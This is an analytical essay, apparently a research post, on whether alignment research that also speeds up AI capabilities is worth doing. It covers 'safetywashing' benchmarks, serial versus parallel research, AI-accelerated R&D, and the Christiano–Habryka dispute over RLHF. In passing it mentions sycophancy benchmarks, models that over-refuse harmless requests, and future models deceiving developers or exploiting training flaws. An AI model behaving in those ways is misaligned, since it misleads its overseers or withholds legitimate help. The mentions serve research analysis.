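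| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capabilities. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". MT-Bench is the benchmark closest to the instruction-following team's work, and a larger model would probably do better on it without the team's help.

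Even the formula for the score matters. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had only 20.1%. Ren and colleagues explain this by splitting the Brier score into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

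Here *p* is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence, and lower scores are better. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero, as does one that assigns 90% and is right 90% of the time. But the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09. A team that reported the Brier score could claim better calibration for a model that had only become more accurate.

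### What later studies changed

*Safetywashing* tested models that are now old, and Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B were among the strongest of them. Later work supports its warning about labels but suggests that its individual numbers may not be reliable.

The same gain on the same test can count as a unit of alignment in one study and a unit of capabilities in another. *PropensityBench* (2025) found almost no relationship (a correlation of about 0.10) between how safely models behaved and their general capability, which it measured by LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had used the same ranking, then called Chatbot Arena, as a benchmark of alignment. They also tested GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as a benchmark for scalable oversight, while Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, used it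 to measure general knowledge.

Wang and colleagues also showed how unstable the correlations can be when they compared benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Across seven models, refusing harmful tasks seemed to trade off against recognising harmless records of an agent's actions as harmless, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

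R-Judge, one benchmark in the study, tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in such records. Under its main scoring rule, a model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested, which did distinguish between records.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a much larger comparison of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, keeping 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. They found that benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as which of two people is strong when the text gives no clue. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model can miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests.

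Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to give similar rankings, and sharing this grading method predicted similarity better than sharing a subject did. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Someone who measured only the harmful requests would therefore record progress that might disappear if the harmless ones were counted too. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that they are bad, since "safety" may cover several unrelated things.

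A unit should also reflect how much harm a method prevents, which most benchmarks don't measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% score safety only by the share of tests passed, regardless of how severe the failures are. On such a benchmark, a model's score rises as much when it stops producing a mild insult as when it stops giving instructions for a weapon.

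### From many models to one project

Judging a project requires knowing how its method affects a given model, which a correlation across models doesn't show. Suppose ten models' safety scores rise with their capabilities, and a team then finds a way to raise the fifth model's safety score by ten points without changing anything else. The benchmark would still be closely correlated with capabilities, even though the team improved only safety.

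The correlation may also exist even if neither safety nor capabilities helps the other. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of *Safetywashing* by its authors, pointed out that more capable models are usually newer and so may have had more safety work done on them. A developer could also change the correlation by choosing which models to include. A co-author agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a starting point for finding the problems that larger models won't solve.

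The more direct test is to train a model with and without the method and compare the two. Ren and colleagues doubted that researchers would keep to this, because earlier efforts to control for capabilities had lapsed once a benchmark became popular. But it is feasible. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to invent training methods against ten problems, among them deception and sycophancy. Every method started from a fixed model, and its score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

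share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined results from three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks therefore scores higher (0.5) than one that closes 90% on the first and nothing on the second (zero). For all ten problems, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

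This comes closer than the correlations to a real unit of alignment, at least for problems that have good benchmarks. But it doesn't measure the other half of the ratio, the gain in capabilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's score in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. They had no reason to reject one that raised those scores, even by a lot, though in the units argument such gains must be weighed against the progress in alignment. The experiment also couldn't detect whether an idea would help another company design a better model next year.

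### A negative alignment tax

Some people would count that improvement as a benefit. The reference page *Alignment Tax* defines the tax as the extra cost of building an aligned AI system rather than an unaligned one, including developers' time, computing power and lost performance. It gives a tax of zero as the best case, because nobody would then have a reason to use the unaligned system. According to the 2024 essay on negative alignment taxes, a tax below zero would be better still. If an alignment technique also made models more capable, even companies that care nothing about safety would have to adopt it to stay competitive.

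The essay's main example is RLHF, which made GPT-4 both more useful and less likely to produce dangerous answers than its base model. Commenters doubted that this showed a negative tax. One said that "useful" and "aligned" measured nearly the same thing here, since a model that ignores instructions is neither. Another noted that the training aimed at both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the overall result can look like a negative tax even though the refusals make the model slightly less useful.

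A more serious reply is that the tax on today's products may have little to do with the tax on AGI. Suppose AGI of some kind is ten years away and safe AGI is twelve. The instruction-following method improves products, which attracts investment and brings AGI to eight years away and safe AGI to eleven. The method had a negative tax for every company that used it, but safe AGI now comes three years too late instead of two. The essay accepts that making models more capable through alignment research doesn't necessarily make safe AGI easier to build than unsafe AGI. It expresses hope for techniques powerful enough to change that, but doesn't claim that RLHF is one.

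Wide adoption of a technique is a real benefit that a count of research units leaves out, but its value depends on how well the technique works. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a cheap method that adds artificial documents to the text a model learns from. The method improved the model's alignment with only a marginal effect on its general capabilities. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a related follow-up experiment on another model. Documents about misbehaving AIs made the model less aligned in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed AIs behaving well or badly. A company could therefore easily adopt such a method and still get almost no benefit from it.

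### When a few results do most of the work

The one-for-one calculation also relies on an average unit of research, and research may not have a useful average. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that most of the value of research comes from a small number of people and results. One reason is that factors such as judgement, collaborators and time multiply each other's effects. A researcher with no time produces nothing, however good their judgement and collaborators, while one with plenty of all three produces far more than the typical researcher. Multiplying several independent factors gives many small results and a few very large ones, whereas adding them would give results that cluster around the average. Success also attracts money and colleagues, which widens the gap between researchers.

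Suppose 100 alignment projects each advance capabilities by one unit. One produces 90 units of alignment, and the other 99 produce about a tenth of a unit each. The average ratio is one for one, but no project is close to it. If the break-even ratio were one unit of alignment for every two of capabilities, the set as a whole would pass easily, but 99 of the projects would fail.

A funder who pays for all 100 projects can use the average, and so can someone who has no idea which project is the exception. But the average is hard to find out. A funder who has seen the results of 50 of these projects, picked at random, has an even chance of missing the exception. That funder would then estimate a tenth of a unit for every unit of capabilities, which is ten times too low.

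The leaks could be just as uneven. If one project in 100 leaked 90 units and the rest leaked about a tenth of a unit each, half of the funders with such a record would think that alignment research had almost no side effects. The same project might produce both an unusually large alignment benefit and an unusually large leak, since Ngo expects big breakthroughs in understanding neural networks to be useful in many different ways.

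## Converting research progress into time

The break-even calculation converted the instruction-following team's figures of five units of alignment and fifty of capabilities into six days gained and an hour and a half lost. It assumed that any alignment work brings the solution closer. If the solution is instead held up by other research that nobody can speed up, the five units gain no time, even if everyone accepts the team's figures.

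### Soares's model

Soares based his 2022 objection to "two units for one" on this possibility. In his toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces and work on them in parallel, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years form four chains of 25 years each. Four people can work on the chains at the same time, but the steps within each chain must happen in order, so adding more people can't finish a chain in under 25 years.

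If AGI is 26 years away, the 25-year chains of serial work finish with a year to spare. Suppose a research programme completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings AGI two years closer. Soares calls this trade "a death sentence", because AGI would arrive in year 24, when every chain still has a year to run.

The break-even sum approves the same trade. With the 300 alignment researchers of the 2023 guess, 900 person-years are three years of the whole field's work, and three years gained is more than two years lost. But 300 people would have finished the parallel work in about five years anyway, some two decades before AGI. Finishing it sooner gains nothing, because

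time alignment needs = the longer of (longest chain) and (parallel person-years ÷ researchers)

and a project saves time only if it shortens whichever of the two is longer.

The result changes completely with the length of the chains.

| Longest chain | AGI in 26 years | AGI in 24 years, parallel work done |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | Alignment ready 6 years early | Ready 4 years early |
| 25 years | Ready 1 year early | 1 year late |
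| 30 years | 4 years late | 6 years late |

With 20-year chains, the lost two years do no harm. With 30-year chains, alignment was going to be late anyway, although a government trying to hold AGI back would now have to do so for two years longer. The trade turns success into failure only if the longest chain takes between 24 and 26 years. The trade can also help. If only 30 people were available for the parallel work, they would need 30 years, so even with 20-year chains, alignment would be finished in time only with the programme.

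Nobody has measured the longest chain. Someone with no idea of its length might treat everything from zero to 50 years as equally likely. Losing two years then lowers the chance of finishing in time by four percentage points, and losing an hour and a half lowers it by about three in a million. The second reduction is tiny, but it is still a net loss if the parallel work would have been finished in time anyway.

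The model is also one-sided, because it assumes that any capabilities progress brings AGI closer. Capabilities research may also involve steps that must be done in order. Epoch AI argues that limits on parallel research could slow or even prevent an explosion of progress after AI has taken over research and development. If AGI depends on one difficult insight, or on having enough data centres, fifty units of capabilities progress elsewhere may not bring it any closer.

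### Which research is serial

Soares's clearest example of parallel research is studying how an artificial mind thinks. With good enough tools for seeing inside it, many researchers could divide up the observations. His clearest example of serial research is theory, such as working out what minds and optimisation are, or finding the right concepts for thinking about them. He places much current alignment research somewhere in between. As a rule of thumb, he considers research more parallel the closer it is to observing existing systems. The instruction-following method is near the parallel end, since many teams can try variations on the same model at once.

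Soares thinks new concepts take a long time partly because one person has to hold the whole problem in mind and rebuild it. His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. A field can also spend years building on a subtly wrong framework. A new generation often replaces it, because they have learned enough from it to see what is wrong and are young enough to start again. Soares sees this pattern in mathematical analysis, metamathematics and quantum physics. If alignment needs three such rounds, he doubts that five years could be enough, however many people work on it.

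These examples are weak evidence for any particular number of years. Einstein took about eight years, from his first idea in 1907 to the finished equations in 1915. Quantum physics took about 25 years from Planck's work in 1900 to a general theory, which matches Soares's chains, but those years included a world war. Soares also chose fields famous for changing their basic concepts, and people disagree about whether alignment is such a field.

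Soares makes an exception for some theoretical work that might advance capabilities, especially work resembling agent foundations. This work is more serial than most alignment research, so it makes progress where he thinks progress is most needed. He also expects that if it ever made AI more capable, it would already have taught researchers a great deal about alignment. The people who do it don't publish record-breaking machine learning results, and he thinks they would be more likely to keep a dangerous discovery quiet. If they did reveal one, few capabilities researchers would be paying attention. He warns, however, that although unusual research is less likely than mainstream research to shorten the timeline, it could shorten it by more, because nobody else was about to have the same idea.

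His own model only partly supports this exception. If theorists shorten one of four equal chains, they gain nothing, because the other three still take 25 years. They help much more by starting a neglected chain. If AGI is 26 years away and nobody starts a 25-year chain for two years, that chain will finish a year late even if no project speeds up AGI.

### Shorter chains, engineering and craft

More people can shorten a chain if they try different routes. Soares accepts that routes differ in length and that a larger field should therefore finish somewhat sooner, though not in proportion to its size. Suppose any approach takes ten years plus a random delay that averages 15 years, so one team needs 25 years on average. If three teams work independently on different approaches, the first to succeed needs 15 years on average, and with 15 teams it needs 11. (This assumes an exponential distribution,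 for which the shortest of *n* delays averages 15/*n* years.) Three teams would probably be enough to make Soares's trade worthwhile, but no number of teams could finish in under ten years. This speedup also depends on the teams being independent, and Soares suspects that the first generation of researchers may not even be able to see the routes that work.

Others reply that alignment will be more like engineering than mathematics, and that engineers can divide up a problem and test many designs at once. Paul Christiano takes a similarly practical view in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He recommends solving real problems one at a time and believes researchers can implement complicated schemes in small steps, since most of the difficulties shrink with experience.

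The history of RLHF suggests that engineering also has chains of steps that must happen in order, but shorter ones. Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015. He and his colleagues at OpenAI got a first version working after he joined in 2017, and a larger team completed the first version for language models in 2019. His original schedule for language models was about 2.5 times too optimistic. An early trial in 2017, before the transformer came out, hadn't looked promising enough to expand, so some of the delay may have come from waiting for better models. If each step in aligning AGI took the same four years, five steps in a row would fit comfortably into Soares's shortened timeline, but seven would not.

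A related reply is that practical know-how may be enough to align the first AGIs, much as people built steam engines before they understood thermodynamics. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, makes a similar case in an exchange recounted in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*. Thomas agrees that today's methods won't work on AI of unlimited power, but argues that a moderately powerful AI might help align a slightly more powerful one, and so on, until some system can help prevent anyone from building reckless AI. Researchers could then take as long as they needed to work out the theory.

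The essay's author doubts that this avoids the hard part. An AI that could invent the necessary technology quickly would have to pursue abstract goals reliably even as its understanding of the world changed. This is one of the theoretical problems the craft was supposed to postpone. Slightly different training might also make the same AI dangerous.

In Soares's model, a craft moves researchers' deadline from the first AGI to the first AI too powerful for the craft. After the fatal trade, the chains need only one more year when AGI arrives, so the craft would have to keep working for a year. If AGI came two years from now, the craft would have to keep working for 23 years.

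The essay also contains some of the few numerical estimates on this question. Its author thinks it at least 60% likely that aligning superintelligence is very hard, and could understand someone giving only a 15% chance that it requires a pause of 10 to 30 years. In the author's view, even 15% would make Anthropic's strategy of racing to stay at the frontier look crazy. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic agreed that 15% would matter but put the chance at about 5%, and later at 2 to 5%. Hatfield-Dodds might give a much higher probability that the problem takes some minimum number of years of serial research with models stronger than today's. These are personal guesses, but they show that people can agree on the logic of Soares's model and still disagree about whether it describes the world.

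### Safety work close to dangerous systems

Christiano also questions how much an early year of safety research is worth. He expects the great majority of effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to posing a risk, because they can then study real examples of a model deceiving its developers or exploiting flaws in its training. He thinks a lot of older alignment work dealt with problems that RLHF solves and missed the important ways RLHF fails. If so, some early theorists were pursuing lines of research that nobody needed to finish.

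Christiano adds that slowing progress now can make it faster later. If developers hold back a technique that reveals what models can do, investors and the public will underestimate AI for longer, then react more abruptly when they find out. If spending on training grows more slowly for a while, companies will have more room to increase it suddenly. People in the field call this stored-up potential an overhang. He concludes that these effects together "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF.

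To see when this works, suppose AGI is ten years away. The field produces one unit of alignment progress a year for the first eight years, then ten a year for the last two, when researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study.

| What happens | Early years | Late years | Units of alignment before AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 8 | 2 | 28 |
| A project costs one early year | 7 | 2 | 27 |
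| A project costs one late year | 8 | 1 | 18 |
| Restraint adds an early year, overhang takes one late month | 9 | 1 year 11 months | 28.2 |
| Restraint adds an early year, overhang takes six late months | 9 | 1.5 | 24 |

With one month of overhang, the extra year is worth a sixth of a unit instead of a whole one, which fits Christiano's word "most". If overhang takes more than about five weeks, restraint does more harm than good, even though AGI arrives later. The table also shows that the result depends heavily on which year a project removes. Someone who uses Christiano's argument to excuse a project has to believe that the project brings the late period forward without shortening it.

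Soares had already answered a version of this argument in an imagined dialogue with a capabilities researcher. The researcher says that once dangerous AI is close, the best minds will work on alignment with plenty of money, so a huge amount of work will get done in a few years. Soares expects those years to be very few, because several groups will make the same discoveries, secrets will leak and somebody will press on. He also points out that adding researchers doesn't speed up serial research, which the "units" in the table don't account for. In two late years, a field with ten times the output does 20 units of parallel work, but a 25-year chain of serial work still advances by only two years, unless the new systems speed up the thinking itself. Christiano's argument that losing early years matters little therefore applies much less to theory than to experimental work.

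### The pace in 2026

Both men wrote before AI did much AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In January, METR (2026) estimated that these horizons had doubled every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

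The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress at the January rate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with OpenAI's data on its own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer, which is about 22 months of progress at the January rate.

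Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude was leading. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the share was about 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how staff did them, and had a separate Claude model rate the level of automation. The estimate therefore relies on Claude's judgement of its own role, and it measures a share of tasks rather than the speed of research.

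METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times with other companies' models included. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

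### Whether AI labour shortens the chains

If AI only adds the equivalent of more researchers, it speeds up the 900 years of parallel work but not the chains. Cotra, a researcher at METR who didn't work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI is already doing more than that. Cotra tried to calculate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled.

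A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used in training and the quality of the algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

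Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. If that is right and also applies to alignment theory, a 25-year chain would take two and a half years. But the tenfold figure is very uncertain and comes from capabilities research at a single company.

The speed-up also may not extend to the kind of thinking Soares had in mind. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much. METR's November tests included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff judged none of them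 useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing between half-formed concepts is probably more like those tasks than like programming. However, Epoch AI points out that AI systems could improve their research taste (their sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) much faster than people can.

AI help might even distract people from the chains. The essay on Anthropic and technical philosophy describes its author being drawn towards the sort of problem that language models are good at. Alignment researchers already have reasons to replace a hard problem with an easier one, and AI help with the easier one gives them another reason.

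Partial help may not be enough, because AI speeds up capabilities too. Suppose it makes capabilities research twice as fast, so that the 26 years in Soares's model become 13. Suppose also that it speeds up a share *s* of each chain tenfold and does nothing for the rest. The chain then takes

25 × (1 − *s*) + 2.5 × *s* years

If *s* is a fifth, the chain takes 20.5 years, which would have been soon enough under the old timeline but is now more than seven years late. If *s* is a half, it takes 13.75 years and is nine months late. The chain finishes in time only if AI speeds up at least about 53% of it. The rest, such as waiting for experiments or for a new generation of researchers, limits how short the chain can get, however good the assistants are.

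Some people now expect far less time than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. If AGI followed a year later, a 25-year chain would finish too late even at ten times the speed, because it would still take two and a half years.

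### What a month is worth

If AI speeds up alignment research shortly before AGI, time becomes more valuable in that period. Suppose alignment researchers work ten times as fast during the last year before AGI. A month in that year would produce as much alignment research as ten ordinary months, so the two years lost in Soares's trade would be worth less than two and a half months of the last year. In that case, a government able to delay AGI by only one month should save the delay for the last year.

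When an alignment project also speeds up capabilities, the effect depends on which month researchers lose. If better AI assistants and AGI both arrive a month sooner, researchers lose a month of work without those assistants. They lose a more valuable month, one with the assistants' help, if the project shortens the time between helpful AI and dangerous AI. The instruction-following method could do both, since it makes a better assistant today and brings in money for building the next model.

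The same acceleration makes the break-even calculation easier to pass, because each unit of capabilities progress converts to less time. If capabilities research goes twice as fast, a discovery worth a month of progress at the old pace brings AGI only two weeks closer, and the team's hour and a half becomes 45 minutes. But AGI is also twice as close, so the project uses up the same fraction of the remaining time. If alignment research hasn't sped up, the field will complete only half as much of it before AGI arrives. A project can therefore pass the calculation more easily in 2026 than in 2023 just because alignment has fallen further behind.

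## Estimating what would have happened anyway

If a rival company was about to find the same instruction-following method, the team in the opening example deserves less credit for the six days it gained on alignment and less blame for bringing AGI an hour and a half closer. Only a project's counterfactual effect, the difference it makes, should count. People who defend dual-use research often say that somebody else would have made the capabilities advance anyway, but they seldom say the same about the alignment advance that came with it.

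### The same discount on both sides

Let *p* be the probability that somebody else would have done the same work at about the same time. On average, the project then makes only 1 − *p* of the difference it appears to make:

expected gain = (1 − *p*) × *A*/*a*

expected loss = (1 − *p*) × *C*/*c*

The factor 1 − *p* cancels when you divide the gain by the loss. If *p* is 80%, the team's gain shrinks from six days to 1.2 days and its loss from an hour and a half to 18 minutes, so the gain is still about 100 times the loss. Likewise, a higher *p* makes a harmful project less harmful but never makes it beneficial.

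The excuse that the capabilities progress would have happened anyway works only if other people are more likely to supply it than to supply the alignment progress. A project with one unit of alignment progress and fifty of capabilities progress gained 23 hours and lost 41, based on the headcounts of the four leading companies. The table applies different discounts to this project.

| Chance that others supply the alignment progress | Chance that others supply the capabilities progress | Expected gain | Expected loss | Worth doing? |
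|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 23 hours | 41 hours | No |
| 50% | 50% | 11.5 hours | 20.5 hours | No |
| 90% | 90% | 2.3 hours | 4.1 hours | No |
| 0% | 50% | 23 hours | 20.5 hours | Yes |
| 50% | 0% | 11.5 hours | 41 hours | No |

The fourth row is plausible. Companies pay for useful products, so many people look for ways to make models more useful, and far fewer look for ways to make them safe in situations no customer will encounter. But if the method is a single training recipe, anyone who finds it gets both the commercial benefit and the alignment benefit, and *p* is the same for both. The two probabilities differ when a rival could have improved its product in another way, such as with a cruder recipe that pleases customers but teaches nobody anything about alignment.

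Someone else would usually have made the same discovery later, so it can be easier to think about delay than about probability. Suppose the method makes alignment research 5% faster and capabilities research 2% faster, and nobody else would have found it for a year. The project gains 5% of a year on alignment, or 18 days, and brings AGI about seven days closer. If a rival was three months behind, the project gains four and a half days on alignment and brings AGI a little under two days closer. The ratio is 2.5 to 1 in both cases. It changes only if the two delays differ, for instance if companies would have found the commercial use within months but nobody would have cared enough to find the safety use for years.

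A commenter under Paul Christiano's 2023 defence of RLHF argued that his work on it made no difference if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that the main effect of most science and engineering is to make something happen sooner or in a different way. He added that if nobody else would have done the work, one still has to compare the harm with the benefit. But the commenter's first point does give researchers a reason to pick another project when *p* is high. As *p* approaches one, the benefit disappears along with the harm, and the researcher has spent years on something the world was about to get anyway.

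### How many people are really competing

People who expect somebody else to do the work usually argue that the field is so large, with perhaps 300,000 people working on AI, that a few alignment researchers can hardly change its course by accident. Charlie Steiner made that guess of 300,000 in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, but rejected the argument there.

Steiner uses robustness as an example. ICML 2022, one of the largest machine learning conferences, had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper would amount to a fiftieth of that output. The true share is smaller because other conferences also publish such papers. But many of the 50 have little to do with AGI, such as those offering a simple trick for protecting today's language models from attack, which isn't intended for use in an AGI. Researchers who take AGI seriously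 look for a different sort of robustness, which matters more for both aligning and building a superintelligence. Steiner guesses that this reduces the effective number of competing papers to about ten.

If the group has 10 people instead of 300,000, one person does a tenth of its work each year. A unit of capabilities then brings AGI 36 days closer instead of two minutes, while a unit of alignment still gains 1.2 days. Breaking even therefore takes 30 units of alignment for every unit of capabilities, rather than one for every 1,000.

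These figures hold only if progress in that subfield determines when AGI arrives. If the ten researchers would have finished years before anyone had enough computing power to use their results, speeding them up brings AGI no closer. Someone unsure can multiply the 36 days by the probability that this problem is holding up AGI. One unit of alignment and one of capabilities then break even if that probability is one in 30, or about 3%. That threshold is low enough to concern anyone working on a problem that looks central to AGI.

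The alignment side needs the same correction. If only ten people do alignment research that matters for this problem, and alignment can't be solved without that research, a unit of alignment also gains 36 days, and the break-even ratio is one for one. Reducing the number of researchers counted on only one side can produce whichever answer one wants. Having fewer researchers also makes it less likely that someone else was about to have the same idea, which lowers *p* and increases both the benefit and the harm.

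Steiner cites RLHF as evidence that a small group can matter. Christiano worked on it for the sake of alignment before people looking for profit did.

### RLHF from 2017 to ChatGPT

Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on costly human judgements was impractical. He had more ambitious schemes in mind, in which AI systems help people judge work they can't assess alone, but none of them could work unless this basic method did.

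When Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered starting with feedback generated by a program instead of by people. His manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, convinced him to use human feedback straight away, and the project was surprisingly successful. Geoffrey Irving led the larger team that applied the method to language models. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe ended up leading the effort to use it in products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to go back to theory.

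OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Christiano published his defence of RLHF that January.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano argues that RLHF was a foundation for harder alignment work. For example, debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, needs the same methods for learning from an expensive human overseer. RLHF also makes it easier to produce realistic examples of the failures that worry him, such as a model that learns to mislead a weak overseer. Few people are persuaded by speculative claims about how RLHF will fail if nobody has built it or seen the failure.

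As for the harm, he thought RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but by then others would certainly have developed it. He also disliked the idea of slowing AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against new ones.

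Long after publishing the post, he added a footnote with numerical estimates, which he called wild guesses, of the effect of his work on RLHF and early language model training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He put himself among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but not among the top 10. He guessed that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He didn't consider this a major harm, partly because people were doing so little per week in 2018 to reduce the risk from AI.

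Even Christiano's modest guess about himself is roughly 900 times what the headcount formula gives for one average worker among 300,000, who would bring AGI about seven minutes closer in four years. The formula would give his figure for one of about 330 workers. He wasn't an average worker and RLHF wasn't an average project, but the people who appeal to the units argument mostly don't think their own projects are average either.

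### The ten-billion-dollar objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that he was "very confused" by the claim that RLHF mattered little to profits. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

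Habryka also rejected the defence that others would have done RLHF anyway. No other company focused on capabilities had set it up in the years before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which he didn't count because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He also remembered people defending their work on RLHF by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them. If they use that argument to claim the benefit, they have to accept that it applies to the harm too.

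Christiano asked how $10 billion could be right when so many other things had also influenced investment, such as GPT-3, the existence of OpenAI and Google's decisions about its own models. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that it could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on products. The product-dependent variation would then be $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is between 8% and 20% of that. He didn't find that share surprising for the most successful AI product so far.

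One commenter noted that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the whole. If neither of two co-founders would have started a company without the other, each made the difference between the company and no company, so their effects add up to two companies. Christiano pointed out that variances have to add up to 100%, but the sizes of the effects do not. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each account for $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

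Christiano said he was probably happy to accept the $10 billion figure, since it was only 2 to 5% of such a large total. He estimated that a rise of that size would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. If progress were proportional to money, a 2 to 5% rise for one year would save about one to two and a half weeks. His estimate of less than a week is lower because it allows for diminishing returns. He thought AGI would probably come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

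Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had shortened the timeline to AGI by 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the new money to go much more directly into AGI than most AI investment does, and so to shorten the timeline three to five times as much, which turns one to two weeks into three to ten. The rest of his estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies. After seeing the UBS figures, he raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by another 50%.

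The estimate also depends on total investment. Another commenter thought Habryka's figure for 2023 was much too high and guessed that the major companies would invest a total of about $50 billion. An extra $10 billion would then be a 20% increase, and Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks would be too low.

### Where the two of them differ

By the end they mostly agreed about the money itself, but they still disagreed about what effect it had and how much of it was due to RLHF.

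| Question | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Would imitating good dialogues have worked about as well? | Yes | No, because RLHF is more flexible and easier to control |
| What made ChatGPT a success? | Mainly the chat format, easy access and public surprise at how good models already were | RLHF, for at least half of it |
| Would somebody else have built RLHF? | Yes, once it mattered commercially | Doubtful, since nobody independent had |
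| How much did ChatGPT add to investment? | Accepts $10 billion, or 2–5% | $10 billion, later 50% more |
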